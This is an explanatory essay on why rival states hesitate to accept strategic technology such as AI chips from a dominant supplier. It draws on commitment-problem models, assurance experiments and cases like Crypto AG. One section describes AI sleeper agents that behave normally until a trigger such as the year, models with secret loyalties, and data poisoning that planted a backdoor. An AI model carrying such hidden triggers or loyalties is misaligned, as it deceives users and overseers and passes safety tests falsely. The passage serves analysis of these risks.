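# Why states distrust strategic technology offered by a dominant supplier, and what could make the offer credible

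## What does a state risk when it accepts strategic technology from a much stronger one?

States that lead in an important technology sometimes offer to sell it, share it or place it under joint control, and a rival may refuse. By early November 2026, for example, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an AI processor that no Chinese alternative yet matched. About 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

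A state that accepts strategic technology from a much stronger one exposes itself to whatever the stronger state does next, and that exposure can outweigh considerable benefits. Refusing a useful technology can therefore be reasonable, even when it looks like pride or paranoia from outside. Such refusals predate AI, as when the Soviet Union turned down American offers on atomic energy in the 1940s and on missile defence in the 1980s.

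A *dominant supplier* is a state, together with the firms under its jurisdiction, that is far ahead in a strategic technology and offers some of it to others. The *recipient* is the state deciding whether to accept, and it is a *rival* recipient if it competes with the supplier for security or power. The definition of a supplier includes firms because rivals tend to group them with their government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of the private laboratory Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

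*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) defines how strategic a technology is, roughly, as its importance times its externality times its nationalization. Importance is economic or military usefulness. Externality covers the effects on the rest of the country that firms and military branches don't consider when they decide what to invest in. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects set nations against each other instead of spreading freely to everyone. Because the factors are multiplied, a low score on any one makes the technology less strategic. Machine guns, for example, matter in war, but a state can buy them on an open market, so their supply doesn't need a head of government's attention.

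A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could get its way against every rival and keep that position. Experts disagree about whether AI could give a state such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the case that it could. On this view, advanced AI would produce new weapons, including cyberattacks that might disable a rival's means of retaliation, and past a certain point the leader could hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state could use AI to dominate its rivals militarily.

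Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle for a state that leads in AI, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, tries to show how the leader might overcome them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI did most of the leader's engineering, its interceptors might cost only $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors, along with the satellites and underwater drones needed to hunt submarines.

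The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state without advanced AI has many possible ways to respond to a state that has it. If its missiles stopped getting through, for example, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the AI leader's territory in advance. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that finds all but one submarine has still failed. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AI strong enough to overwhelm today's rivals might not overwhelm rivals whose own AI is only slightly behind.

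Much of this depends on how fast AI advances, because countermeasures take time to build. Lalwani allows that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Patell and Guest, who lean towards the sceptics, say only that it is far from clear such an advantage is possible. But a recipient has to act before the question is settled, and its fears affect what it does whether or not they are sound. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

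### Three fears

A supplier may promise steady access, or promise never to turn its lead against the recipient, and later break that promise even if it was sincere at the time. Patell and Guest call the worst outcome "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

A second fear is that the product hides a *backdoor* (a way to enter, read or control the system) or a *kill switch* (a means of disabling it from a distance). In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that this was about two weeks after Washington had let the company resume selling them to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The suspicion did have a public source, as American lawmakers had wanted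 tracking functions in exported chips, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Kill switches can also be disclosed to the buyer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in the Perry World House volume that sellers could put remote off-switches on advanced chips as a stated condition of sale, and use them if a buyer breaks agreed safety rules or withdraws from inspections. A recipient that signed such a contract would know about the switch, but would have to worry about how the seller might use it.

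A state that accepts strategic technology risks becoming dependent on the supplier, which can exploit that dependence without lying or breaking a promise. Ding and Dafoe say this kind of dependence arises when an asset is essential, has few substitutes, and has a supply concentrated enough for an adversary to cut it off. Germany knowingly relied on Chilean nitrates for its explosives when it entered the First World War, and the British blockade stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe put integrated circuits, from 1980 to the present, in the same class.

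The same thing could happen with AI that a leading state shares out of apparent goodwill. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that some arrangements would make recipients dependent on leading states, which could use that dependence to influence them. They add that a leading state might see this as an advantage.

One risk is that the supply will stop, and Nvidia's H200 chip is a small example. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the H200 product family to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's own import restrictions may have contributed, but a Chinese firm that had planned around a steady supply of H200s would still have been left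 without them.

These fears are worth separating because evidence about one may be irrelevant to another. Engineers who take a chip apart and find nothing hidden in it have learned nothing about what the next American president will do with export licences.

An *information problem* also differs from a *commitment problem*. In an information problem, the recipient holds back because it does not know what the supplier intends. Patell and Guest treat a problem as purely informational if it would disappear once states had complete information about one another's motives and capabilities. A commitment problem would remain even then. If leaders in Beijing could read the mind of every official in Washington and found only goodwill, they would still have grounds to hesitate, because other people will hold those offices later and the present officials may come to want more once dominance is within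 reach. American policy on advanced chips has already changed a good deal. Washington imposed controls in 2022, tightened them, and in 2025 agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

Openness can solve an information problem, but it does much less for a commitment problem, which requires changing what the supplier will later want to do or be able to do. The two problems overlap, because a public promise informs the recipient and also puts the supplier's reputation at risk if it breaks the promise.

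### A rule for accepting or refusing

A simple expected-value calculation puts all this on one scale. Let B be the benefit of an honest deal, L the loss if the deal turns bad, q the probability that it does, and R the value of refusing. The recipient should accept if

B(1 − q) − Lq > R

The left side is the average result of accepting: a gain of B with probability 1 − q, and a loss of L with probability q. Rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

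q < (B − R) / (B + L)

If B = 10, L = 200 and R = 0 (illustrative values in arbitrary units), the loss from betrayal is twenty times the gain from an honest deal, and refusing changes nothing. The recipient should then accept only if the probability of betrayal is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. So even a recipient that is 95% sure the offer is honest, which is a lot of trust between rivals, should turn it down.

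The supplier could fix this by making the offer more generous, but if the recipient puts q at 20%, B would have to rise from 10 to more than 50. Small suspicions also add up. Suppose the recipient sees independent 2% chances of a broken promise, a backdoor and a supply cutoff. It could accept any one of these risks alone, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 5.9%, which is over the limit.

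But refusing the technology usually does the recipient some harm. AsiaOne reported that the price of an eight-card H200 server on China's unofficial market had roughly tripled within a year, to more than 6 million yuan, which gives some idea of how much firms wanted the chips. If the harm from refusing is 5, then R = −5 and the limit rises to 15/210, about 7.1%.

As the supplier's lead grows, the recipient loses more by staying out, which favours accepting. But the supplier can also do more damage if it betrays the recipient, so L grows too, which favours refusing. If the loss from refusing and the loss from betrayal both double, to 10 and 400, the limit falls from 7.1% to 4.9%. If L doubles but the loss from refusing quadruples to 20, the limit rises slightly, to 7.3%. A growing lead can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for accepting, but it raises the stakes of a wrong choice. If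 the supplier has a decisive strategic advantage, L could include the recipient's independence, and it is hard to say what benefit would make up for that.

The rule should count only the danger that accepting the deal adds. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of dominating the recipient whether or not the recipient accepts, and the loss is 200 either way. Refusing is then worth −40. Accepting adds the technology's benefit of 8, for a total of −32, so the recipient should accept. Fear of the leader's power is a reason to refuse only if accepting makes the danger worse, for instance by letting the supplier into the recipient's networks or by weakening a domestic industry that might have caught up.

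The rule also assumes that a government cares only about average outcomes. A government risking its own survival is probably more cautious, so the real limits are probably lower than these.

Rescuing a refused deal requires changing q, L or R. Inspection lowers q by addressing what the product might conceal. In the example with three separate 2% risks, an inspection good enough to rule out a backdoor reduces the total from 5.9% to about 4.0%, which is low enough for the recipient to accept if R = 0. Binding commitments also lower q, by reducing the risk of a broken promise. Patell and Guest distinguish signals that work through cost, some of which would make a hostile act more costly, from *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make such an act impossible or very difficult.

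A recipient that keeps its own chip industry or nuclear deterrent has less to lose when a deal goes bad, which lowers L. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities can resist coercion on its truly vital interests even if it has no advanced AI. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is something like fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on matters the Russians care about enough. In the first example, halving L from 200 to 100 raises the limit from 4.8% to 9.1%, as much as doubling the benefit would. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a state with its own industry also loses less by refusing. If R moves from −5 to 0 while L halves, the limit rises only from 7.1% to 9.1%.

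The supplier can also lower R by making refusal worse for the recipient, through sanctions or threats. In the calculation, lowering R from −5 to −20 doubles the limit to 14.3%. But a threat is evidence about the supplier's intentions. If it raises the recipient's estimate of the risk from 8% to 15%, the recipient will still refuse.

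## Why might a sincere promise not be believed?

A promise can fail to reassure even when the other side knows it is sincere. The clearest account of how this happens comes from research on the causes of war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so two governments in a dispute should nearly always be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identified two main reasons why even rational governments may fail to reach one. The first is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem.

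His simplest illustration of a commitment problem involves two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to keep the peace, even though each understands the other's motives perfectly. In ordinary dealings, the prospect of future business keeps people honest because the victim can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

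Fearon's account of preventive war adds a shift in power over time. A state that expects to grow stronger wants to avoid a fight now, so it promises to be moderate later. But both sides can see that once it is stronger, it will be able to get more by demanding more. The declining state may therefore fight while its chances are still decent, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough. In 1914, for instance, Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so making it would have done little good. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk such a war.

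### A two-period example

Suppose a leader and a weaker rival have stakes worth 1 to divide today and 3 to divide tomorrow. The rival can contest the lead today, whether by war, by sabotage or by racing to build the technology itself. That gives it an even chance of winning everything in both periods, and costs each side 0.1. For the rival, contesting is worth

0.5 × (1 + 3) − 0.1 = 1.9

If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 10%. A contest tomorrow would then be worth only

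0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2

so tomorrow the leader need concede only 0.2. The leader can try to make up for this in advance by handing over all of today's stakes, but the rival then gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. That is well short of 1.9, so it contests.

The contest is wasteful because it gives each side 1.9, while an equal split of both periods would give each side 2. The leader can sincerely want the equal split today. The rival would accept it if it could count on receiving its 1.5 tomorrow, but by then the leader will be able to offer only 0.2 and get away with it.

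*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that in cases like this one, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of the stakes after each side receives what it could secure by fighting. In the example, the stakes are 4 and each side could secure 1.9, so the surplus is 0.2. What the leader could secure by fighting rises from 1.9 today to 2.6 tomorrow, a shift of 0.7, which is far larger than the surplus. Bargaining would break down even if the leader didn't drive the hardest possible bargain. The most it could concede tomorrow without preferring to fight is 0.4, which would bring the rival's total to 1.4, less than the 1.9 the rival could secure by fighting today.

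Powell's rule applies beyond war, whenever two parties can't commit to how they will divide benefits in the future and either can lock in a share now by using power in a way that wastes resources. He uses it to link studies of coups, civil wars and even fights over bureaucratic control. Refusing a dominant supplier's offer in order to keep an independent programme alive would also fit.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the size of the shift and how destructive a contest would be. If the rival's chance tomorrow fell only to 40%, it would accept today's stakes and wait, since waiting would be worth 2.1. In Powell's version with many periods and patient states, if a contest destroys a tenth of the stakes, a deal is possible only if the rival's chance of winning drops by no more than about 11 percentage points. If a contest destroys three-tenths, the limit rises to about 43 points. Nuclear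 weapons should therefore help promises to hold, because they make a contest ruinous for everyone, as long as the weapons keep working.

This also means that a rival far behind may be easier to satisfy than one that is close. If the weaker state's chance today were 30% instead of 50%, contesting would be worth 1.1, so the state would take the 1.2. The commitment problem is worst for a rival that still has a real chance but expects to lose that chance.

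Sometimes the deal itself shifts bargaining power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland could have spared the islands, but it was reluctant largely because it expected Stalin to use the improved position to press for more. The result was a war that both sides would have liked to avoid. A country asked to close its own programme in return for a foreign supply is in a similar position, because after the first contract it would have to negotiate every later one without that programme as an alternative.

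Better information doesn't necessarily prevent conflict, and can make it more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which began the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly to find out. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### The power shift and the type shift

In Fearon's model, states' motives never change. This makes his result stronger, but it leaves out real governments' worry that motives will change. Patell and Guest distinguish two problems that a country leading in AI would face if it promised restraint. The first is a *power shift*, in which the leader becomes so much stronger that the penalties that bind it today may no longer do so. The second is a *type shift*, in which the leader's aims change through new officials or new ambitions.

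In the two-period example, a power shift can quickly make a penalty too small to deter the leader from breaking its promise. To wait peacefully, the rival needs 0.9 tomorrow on top of all of today's stakes. The leader gains 0.7 if it breaks its promise and concedes only 0.2, so a penalty worth more than 0.7 would make the promise believable. But if tomorrow's stakes are 30 instead of 3, the penalty has to exceed 11.5. Patell and Guest note that if AI produces enormous economic growth, sums that look very large now might seem trivial to the country that would have to forfeit them.

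The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest think this is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments can treat a state that breaks its word worse in later dealings, but that matters only if the state still needs them, and one with a decisive advantage might not. Patell and Guest don't think the penalty would disappear entirely, since a country that could prosper and be admired would lose something by ruling as a tyrant.

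For the type shift they give a formula. Let p be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c the cost to the rival of a preventive conflict, and V the rival's loss if the leader exploits the advantage. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V

If losing its independence would be twenty times as bad for the rival as a preventive conflict, a chance of more than 5% that the leader will change is enough to make the rival start one. A country that holds elections would find it hard to keep the chance below that, and a country that doesn't may not find it any easier.

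The formula assumes, though, that the penalty no longer restrains a leader who has turned aggressive. A penalty larger than anything the most ambitious successor could gain by breaking the promise would restrain any leader. A change of aims is dangerous mainly because it increases the penalty required, and the growth in power increases it further.

### Experiments on whether people believe assurances

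Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested part of this on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imagined crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to challenge American forces in the region if Washington refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the area, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam to reopen it.

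Participants then judged, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces later even if it got the islands. As the theory predicts, Chinese military superiority reduced belief in China's restraint by 0.18 points and increased belief in its threat by 0.40 points. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam increased belief in China's restraint by 0.34 points but had no measurable effect on belief in its threat.

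Both effects were modest, with the balance of power and the record each explaining less than 2% of the variation in how far people believed the assurance. Under the strictest correction for multiple tests, the effect of power is statistically significant at the conventional level only if the analysis also controls for participants' backgrounds. Both effects were larger but less precisely measured among the 296 participants who were over 40 and had a college degree, a group the researchers used as a rough stand-in for officials. The effect of power narrowly missed significance in that group.

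The scenario also included a threat, which an offer of technology may not. In the full sample, people were more willing to give in to a strong China than to a weak one, even though they trusted it less, presumably because they feared what would happen if they refused. A supplier whose offer carries no threat would have nothing to offset the distrust its strength creates.

In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a China that broke its word had also behaved more aggressively, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two by keeping the conduct the same and varying only the broken promise. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to read about a massive future military buildup by either China or Japan. Half also read that the buildup could count as a breach of that country's earlier commitment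 to peace.

Hearing about the breach lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and cut the share of people who thought they were likely to believe those commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share of believers was not statistically significant. A broken promise seems to damage a rival's credibility more than a friend's, which is a problem for a leader that needs its rivals to believe it.

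The damage was limited. Takei also measured support for the country's new policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in its government and its people. Of the eight results, four each for China and Japan, only three showed a significant fall, and none was larger for China than for Japan. People who believed China less were still willing to cooperate with it on shared concerns. A government considering breaking its word might find that tolerable.

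The participants in both experiments were ordinary Americans answering questions about foreign countries, not officials in a weaker state considering an American offer. Neither experiment gave one side a nearly decisive advantage. The results show that a record of broken promises makes people less trusting, but Takei leaves open whether the prospect of that distrust would make a powerful government keep its word.

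### Budapest, Libya and Iran

Governments deciding whether to trust a great power look at what happened to other states that did, and three cases come up repeatedly. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

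Russia plainly broke its promise. It is less clear whether the United States and Britain broke theirs. They had promised to consult, and to go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they had not promised to defend it. People still argue about how much protection Ukraine gave up, because the warheads were on its soil but it never had full control over their use. Since 1994 Russia had both recovered its strength and acquired a president with different aims, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more. The case does show that a promise is worth little when breaking it brings no automatic penalty.

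In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle Libya's nuclear programme, which was still in its early stages. According to Cebul and colleagues, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. The assurances seem to have worked in that case. Cebul and colleagues contrast Libya with Iraq, where the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons, and so left him little reason to comply.

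In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Cebul and colleagues say that Washington "arguably" reneged. The qualifier is fair, because the Security Council had authorised the intervention to protect civilians and nobody had foreseen the revolt in 2003. The episode doesn't show that the original assurance was a trick, or that Libya would have had a bomb by 2011 if it had continued its weapons programme. But within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a way to weaken the country before attacking it. To a government worried about its survival, it matters little whether a promise fails through bad faith or through events that the promise did not cover.

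The 2018 American exit from the Iran nuclear deal is the clearest example of a type shift. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States was not much stronger relative to Iran than in 2015, but it had a different president. The case therefore shows how an election can undo a promise, but it provides very little evidence about what a country would do with a decisive advantage.

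Iran was also warned, in an open letter from 47 Republican senators in March 2015, that the next president could cancel the nuclear agreement. It signed anyway, perhaps partly because it could change its mind later. Unlike Libya, which had shipped its equipment out of the country, Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and the people who knew how to run them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% that the deal allowed. A state can accept a promise it doesn't trust if it keeps the means to recover when the promise fails. This gives it only limited protection, since the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

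The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes the political scientist Reid Pauly's case study of the Iranian negotiations. A state that makes threats has to persuade its target that it will not carry them out if the target complies. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book on coercion, adds that making threats more convincing tends to undermine that assurance. For example, sanctions severe enough to make a government negotiate also make it worry that they will be reimposed.

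All three cases are famous because they went badly, so we can't infer from them how often such promises fail. A fairer sample would include President Kennedy's public pledge in 1962 not to invade Cuba, which Takei credits with making a settlement of the missile crisis possible. In the decades that followed, the United States did not invade, even after the Soviet Union, Cuba's protector, collapsed. The promise held through that large shift in power, although the United States may simply not have wanted to invade.

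### Less reassurance may be enough

The two-period example assumes that the rival knows its position is about to collapse. Real governments don't know this, and Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes the leader's task much easier. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy anybody. The leader then only has to keep the rival's overall fear below the level at which the rival would act.

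The same numbers show how much this can help. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability s that its chance of winning tomorrow will fall to 10%, and otherwise expects it to stay at 50%. If its chance holds up, a contest tomorrow is worth 1.4, so the leader would have to concede that much. Given all of today's stakes, the rival expects

1 + 1.4(1 − s) + 0.2s

which is at least 1.9 as long as s is no more than about 42%. If it thinks the collapse only 20% likely, it will wait in return for about three-quarters of today's stakes. The leader still has to give something up, but now a deal exists.

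Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect to catch up eventually. The leader's promise then has to last only until the rival does, so a penalty that would fail over fifty years might still work for five years.

This argument may have limits. A leader has good reason to play down its lead, so a rival can't take its word that the danger is remote. This is Fearon's other problem, private information. The rival's doubt can also disappear. If its estimate of s rises above 42% while it still has an even chance, it will contest after all, and it may watch the leader's progress to judge whether to do so.

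In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a state could then race for it without a significant risk of war only if it kept the project secret, which they think is probably impossible, or if its rivals believed they could win the race themselves. But they think gradual progress would probably not produce such an advantage, because others would keep up. That fits Powell's rule that only large and rapid shifts in power break the bargain.

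Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) describes a way to reduce doubt about motives. It defines trust as a belief about how likely the other side is to prefer cooperation to taking advantage. Two states that trust each other too little for a large deal can start with a small gesture. The gesture has to give up enough that a state planning to cheat would not make it, but little enough that an honest state could bear being wrong about the other side. If it goes well, each side trusts the other more, and they can risk something bigger. Kydd applies the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much deeper cuts in intermediate-range missiles than the Americans had to make, and then announced that he would withdraw troops from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

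Small steps can help with shifts in power as well. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight. A single concession that changes it sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass, can start a war. This is an argument for transferring a technology, or giving up a domestic programme, in stages. But it offers the weaker state only limited comfort, because in this model that state accepts one slightly worse settlement after another, as none is worth a war.

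Kydd's method is less reliable when the leading state expects to dominate. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state on its way to a decisive advantage gains even more from keeping its rivals calm than a restrained one does, so it would willingly make the same gestures and wait. Even an honest record shows only how the people who made it behaved at the strength they had then. Patell and Guest therefore want diplomacy to continue after the leading state has made its promises, so that rivals keep getting new evidence about whether its aims have changed.

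## What could be hidden in supplied technology, and can the recipient find it?

A product can contain something harmful from the day it arrives, whereas a supplier can break a promise only after making the deal. The recipient can examine the product, but an examination can miss a great deal, and even a thorough one may not settle whether the supplier meant any harm.

### What a supplier could hide

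A backdoor can be a weakness in the design rather than an added component. A maker of encryption equipment can make its cipher weaker than it looks, and an inspector searching for parts that don't belong will find nothing. The recipient may never notice, so a backdoor can stay useful for decades. Using a kill switch, by contrast, reveals it, so a supplier would probably save it for a crisis.

Some products send data back to the supplier's country. The House Select Committee on the CCP alleged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the chat app of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek passes users' data to China. A privacy policy may disclose such transfers, and a network engineer can often see where the data goes, though encryption may hide what it contains.

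A supplier that controls a product's updates can deliver a clean product, let the recipient inspect it, and later send an update that adds a backdoor or turns the product off. A recipient that blocks updates avoids this, but is left with security flaws that the supplier would otherwise repair.

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives the answers its developer wants. Nobody can read these numbers the way an engineer reads a program. A supplier could therefore train a model to behave well except under a condition the supplier chooses, known as a trigger. Researchers call such models sleeper agents. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains, the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year, so these models pass standard safety tests. A supplier could also give a model a *secret loyalty*, which makes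 it favour a particular government or company, perhaps only when certain people use it.

Someone other than the supplier may also be able to plant a backdoor in an AI model without the developer's knowledge. War on the Rocks describes research by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data created a backdoor in a mid-sized model, though it only made the model produce gibberish.

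Joint projects carry similar risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that one side could put backdoors in infrastructure the two sides build together.

### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of a supplier hiding something from its buyers involves Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that made cipher machines. More than 120 countries bought its equipment for their embassies and government offices, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the firm.

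Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune from a machine he designed for the US Army in the Second World War. After the war, American codebreakers could read most countries' secret messages, largely because so many governments used his machines. The codebreakers feared losing this access when Hagelin developed a much stronger machine, the CX-52. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how he reached an unwritten understanding with American intelligence in the 1950s about which countries could buy secure equipment. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960, paying him $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year.

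At first the Americans mainly wanted to keep secure machines away from certain countries. Hagelin persuaded Brazil, for example, to exchange secure machines for ones whose messages the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, could read. In 1963 the two agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on how to use the equipment securely. A customer with a secure machine could then be using it insecurely by following the manufacturer's advice.

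The NSA soon began designing the weaknesses itself. One of its experts, Peter Jenks, worked out how to make a cipher's output look random while leaving it predictable enough for the NSA to break. Crypto AG advertised the first machine based on his method as a more secure version of the CX-52, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company in equal shares. Crypto Museum puts the price at about $7 million, and Daily Sabah (2020) at $5.75 million. A chain of trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners so well that even the law firm didn't know who they were. The NSA passed its ciphers to the company through a front company and the American electronics firm Motorola, while the Germans worked through advisers from Siemens. Most of the staff knew nothing of these arrangements. Annual sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than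 51 million in 1975, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*.

The two services used the machines to monitor Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and to give Britain intelligence on Argentina's military during the Falklands War, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. The BND sold its shares to the CIA, which became sole owner in 1994. Journalists published the full story only in 2020.

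Customers had warnings. Letters between Hagelin and an NSA pioneer became public in the 1970s, and President Reagan made careless remarks about intercepted messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know that his machines were rigged, according to the Post account quoted by DV Hardware. But none of this was proof. Ordinary testing wasn't much help either. The Italian Army returned the first 82 units of a machine with an NSA-designed cipher because they had so many technical faults. Buyers notice faults like these, but they can miss a weakened cipher because it works normally for its users.

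The Soviet Union and China never became customers, which the Post attributes to well-founded suspicions about the company's Western ties. That may be right, but its reporters worked from American and German intelligence documents, which are better evidence of what Crypto AG sold than of what officials in Moscow and Beijing thought. The Soviet Union also had its own cipher systems, and had supplied them to North Korea by 1950. In the acceptance rule, its value of refusing, R, was close to zero, so even a mild suspicion would have been enough to stop it from buying.

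Staying away only partly protected the two countries, because American spies apparently learned a great deal about both from the messages of other governments that dealt with them.

### Why inspection is hard

Seeing how a product works may not protect a recipient from the fate of Crypto's customers, even if the product is software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into a *binary*, the instructions that a computer runs.

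Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. When it translates a new copy of itself, it adds the same malicious code to the copy. Its author can then delete that code from the compiler's source, so that an inspector who reads every line will find nothing wrong, but every later compiler built with the old one will still contain it.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a partial answer. An inspector can use a second compiler, from an unrelated source, to help rebuild the suspect one, then compare the rebuilt version with the original bit by bit. If they match, the original is faithful to its source code, unless both compilers contain the same trick. But this works only when building the same source code twice produces the same binary, and many manufacturers can't produce identical builds.

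Chips are even harder to inspect. Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors, and to see them an inspector has to strip away the chip's layers and photograph each one under a powerful microscope, which destroys the chip. The recipient can therefore inspect only a sample, and has to assume that the chips it installs are the same. A supplier that tampered with only a few chips, meant for particular customers, would have a good chance of going undetected.

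Sharing a design instead of a finished product can avoid much of this risk. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The Soviet Union could build its own locks without American parts. Very few countries could build an H200 from its design.

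### How good does a test have to be?

Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 20% chance that a product contains a backdoor, and it has a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of backdoors. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 would have a backdoor, and the test would miss 80 of them. The 800 products without one would also pass. So of the 880 that pass, 80 have a backdoor, or 9.1%. The recipient in the earlier example could accept a risk of at most 4.8%, so it should still refuse a product that passes.

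A test that catches 90% would miss only 20 of the 200. The remaining risk is then 20 in 820, or 2.4%, and the recipient can accept. In general, if p is the suspicion beforehand and d is the share of backdoors that the test catches, a clean result leaves a risk of

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 20%, the test has to catch at least 80% of backdoors to bring the risk down to the limit. A more suspicious recipient, with p at 40%, needs a test that catches at least 92.5%.

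Two mediocre tests can replace one good one if they don't miss the same things. Passing two independent tests that each catch 60% of backdoors would leave a risk of 3.8%. But later updates can undo the benefit of testing. If each update has an independent 1% chance of adding a backdoor, three updates raise a risk of 2.4% to 5.3%, which is more than the recipient should accept. The recipient's limit also has to cover every other way the deal could go wrong, such as a broken promise.

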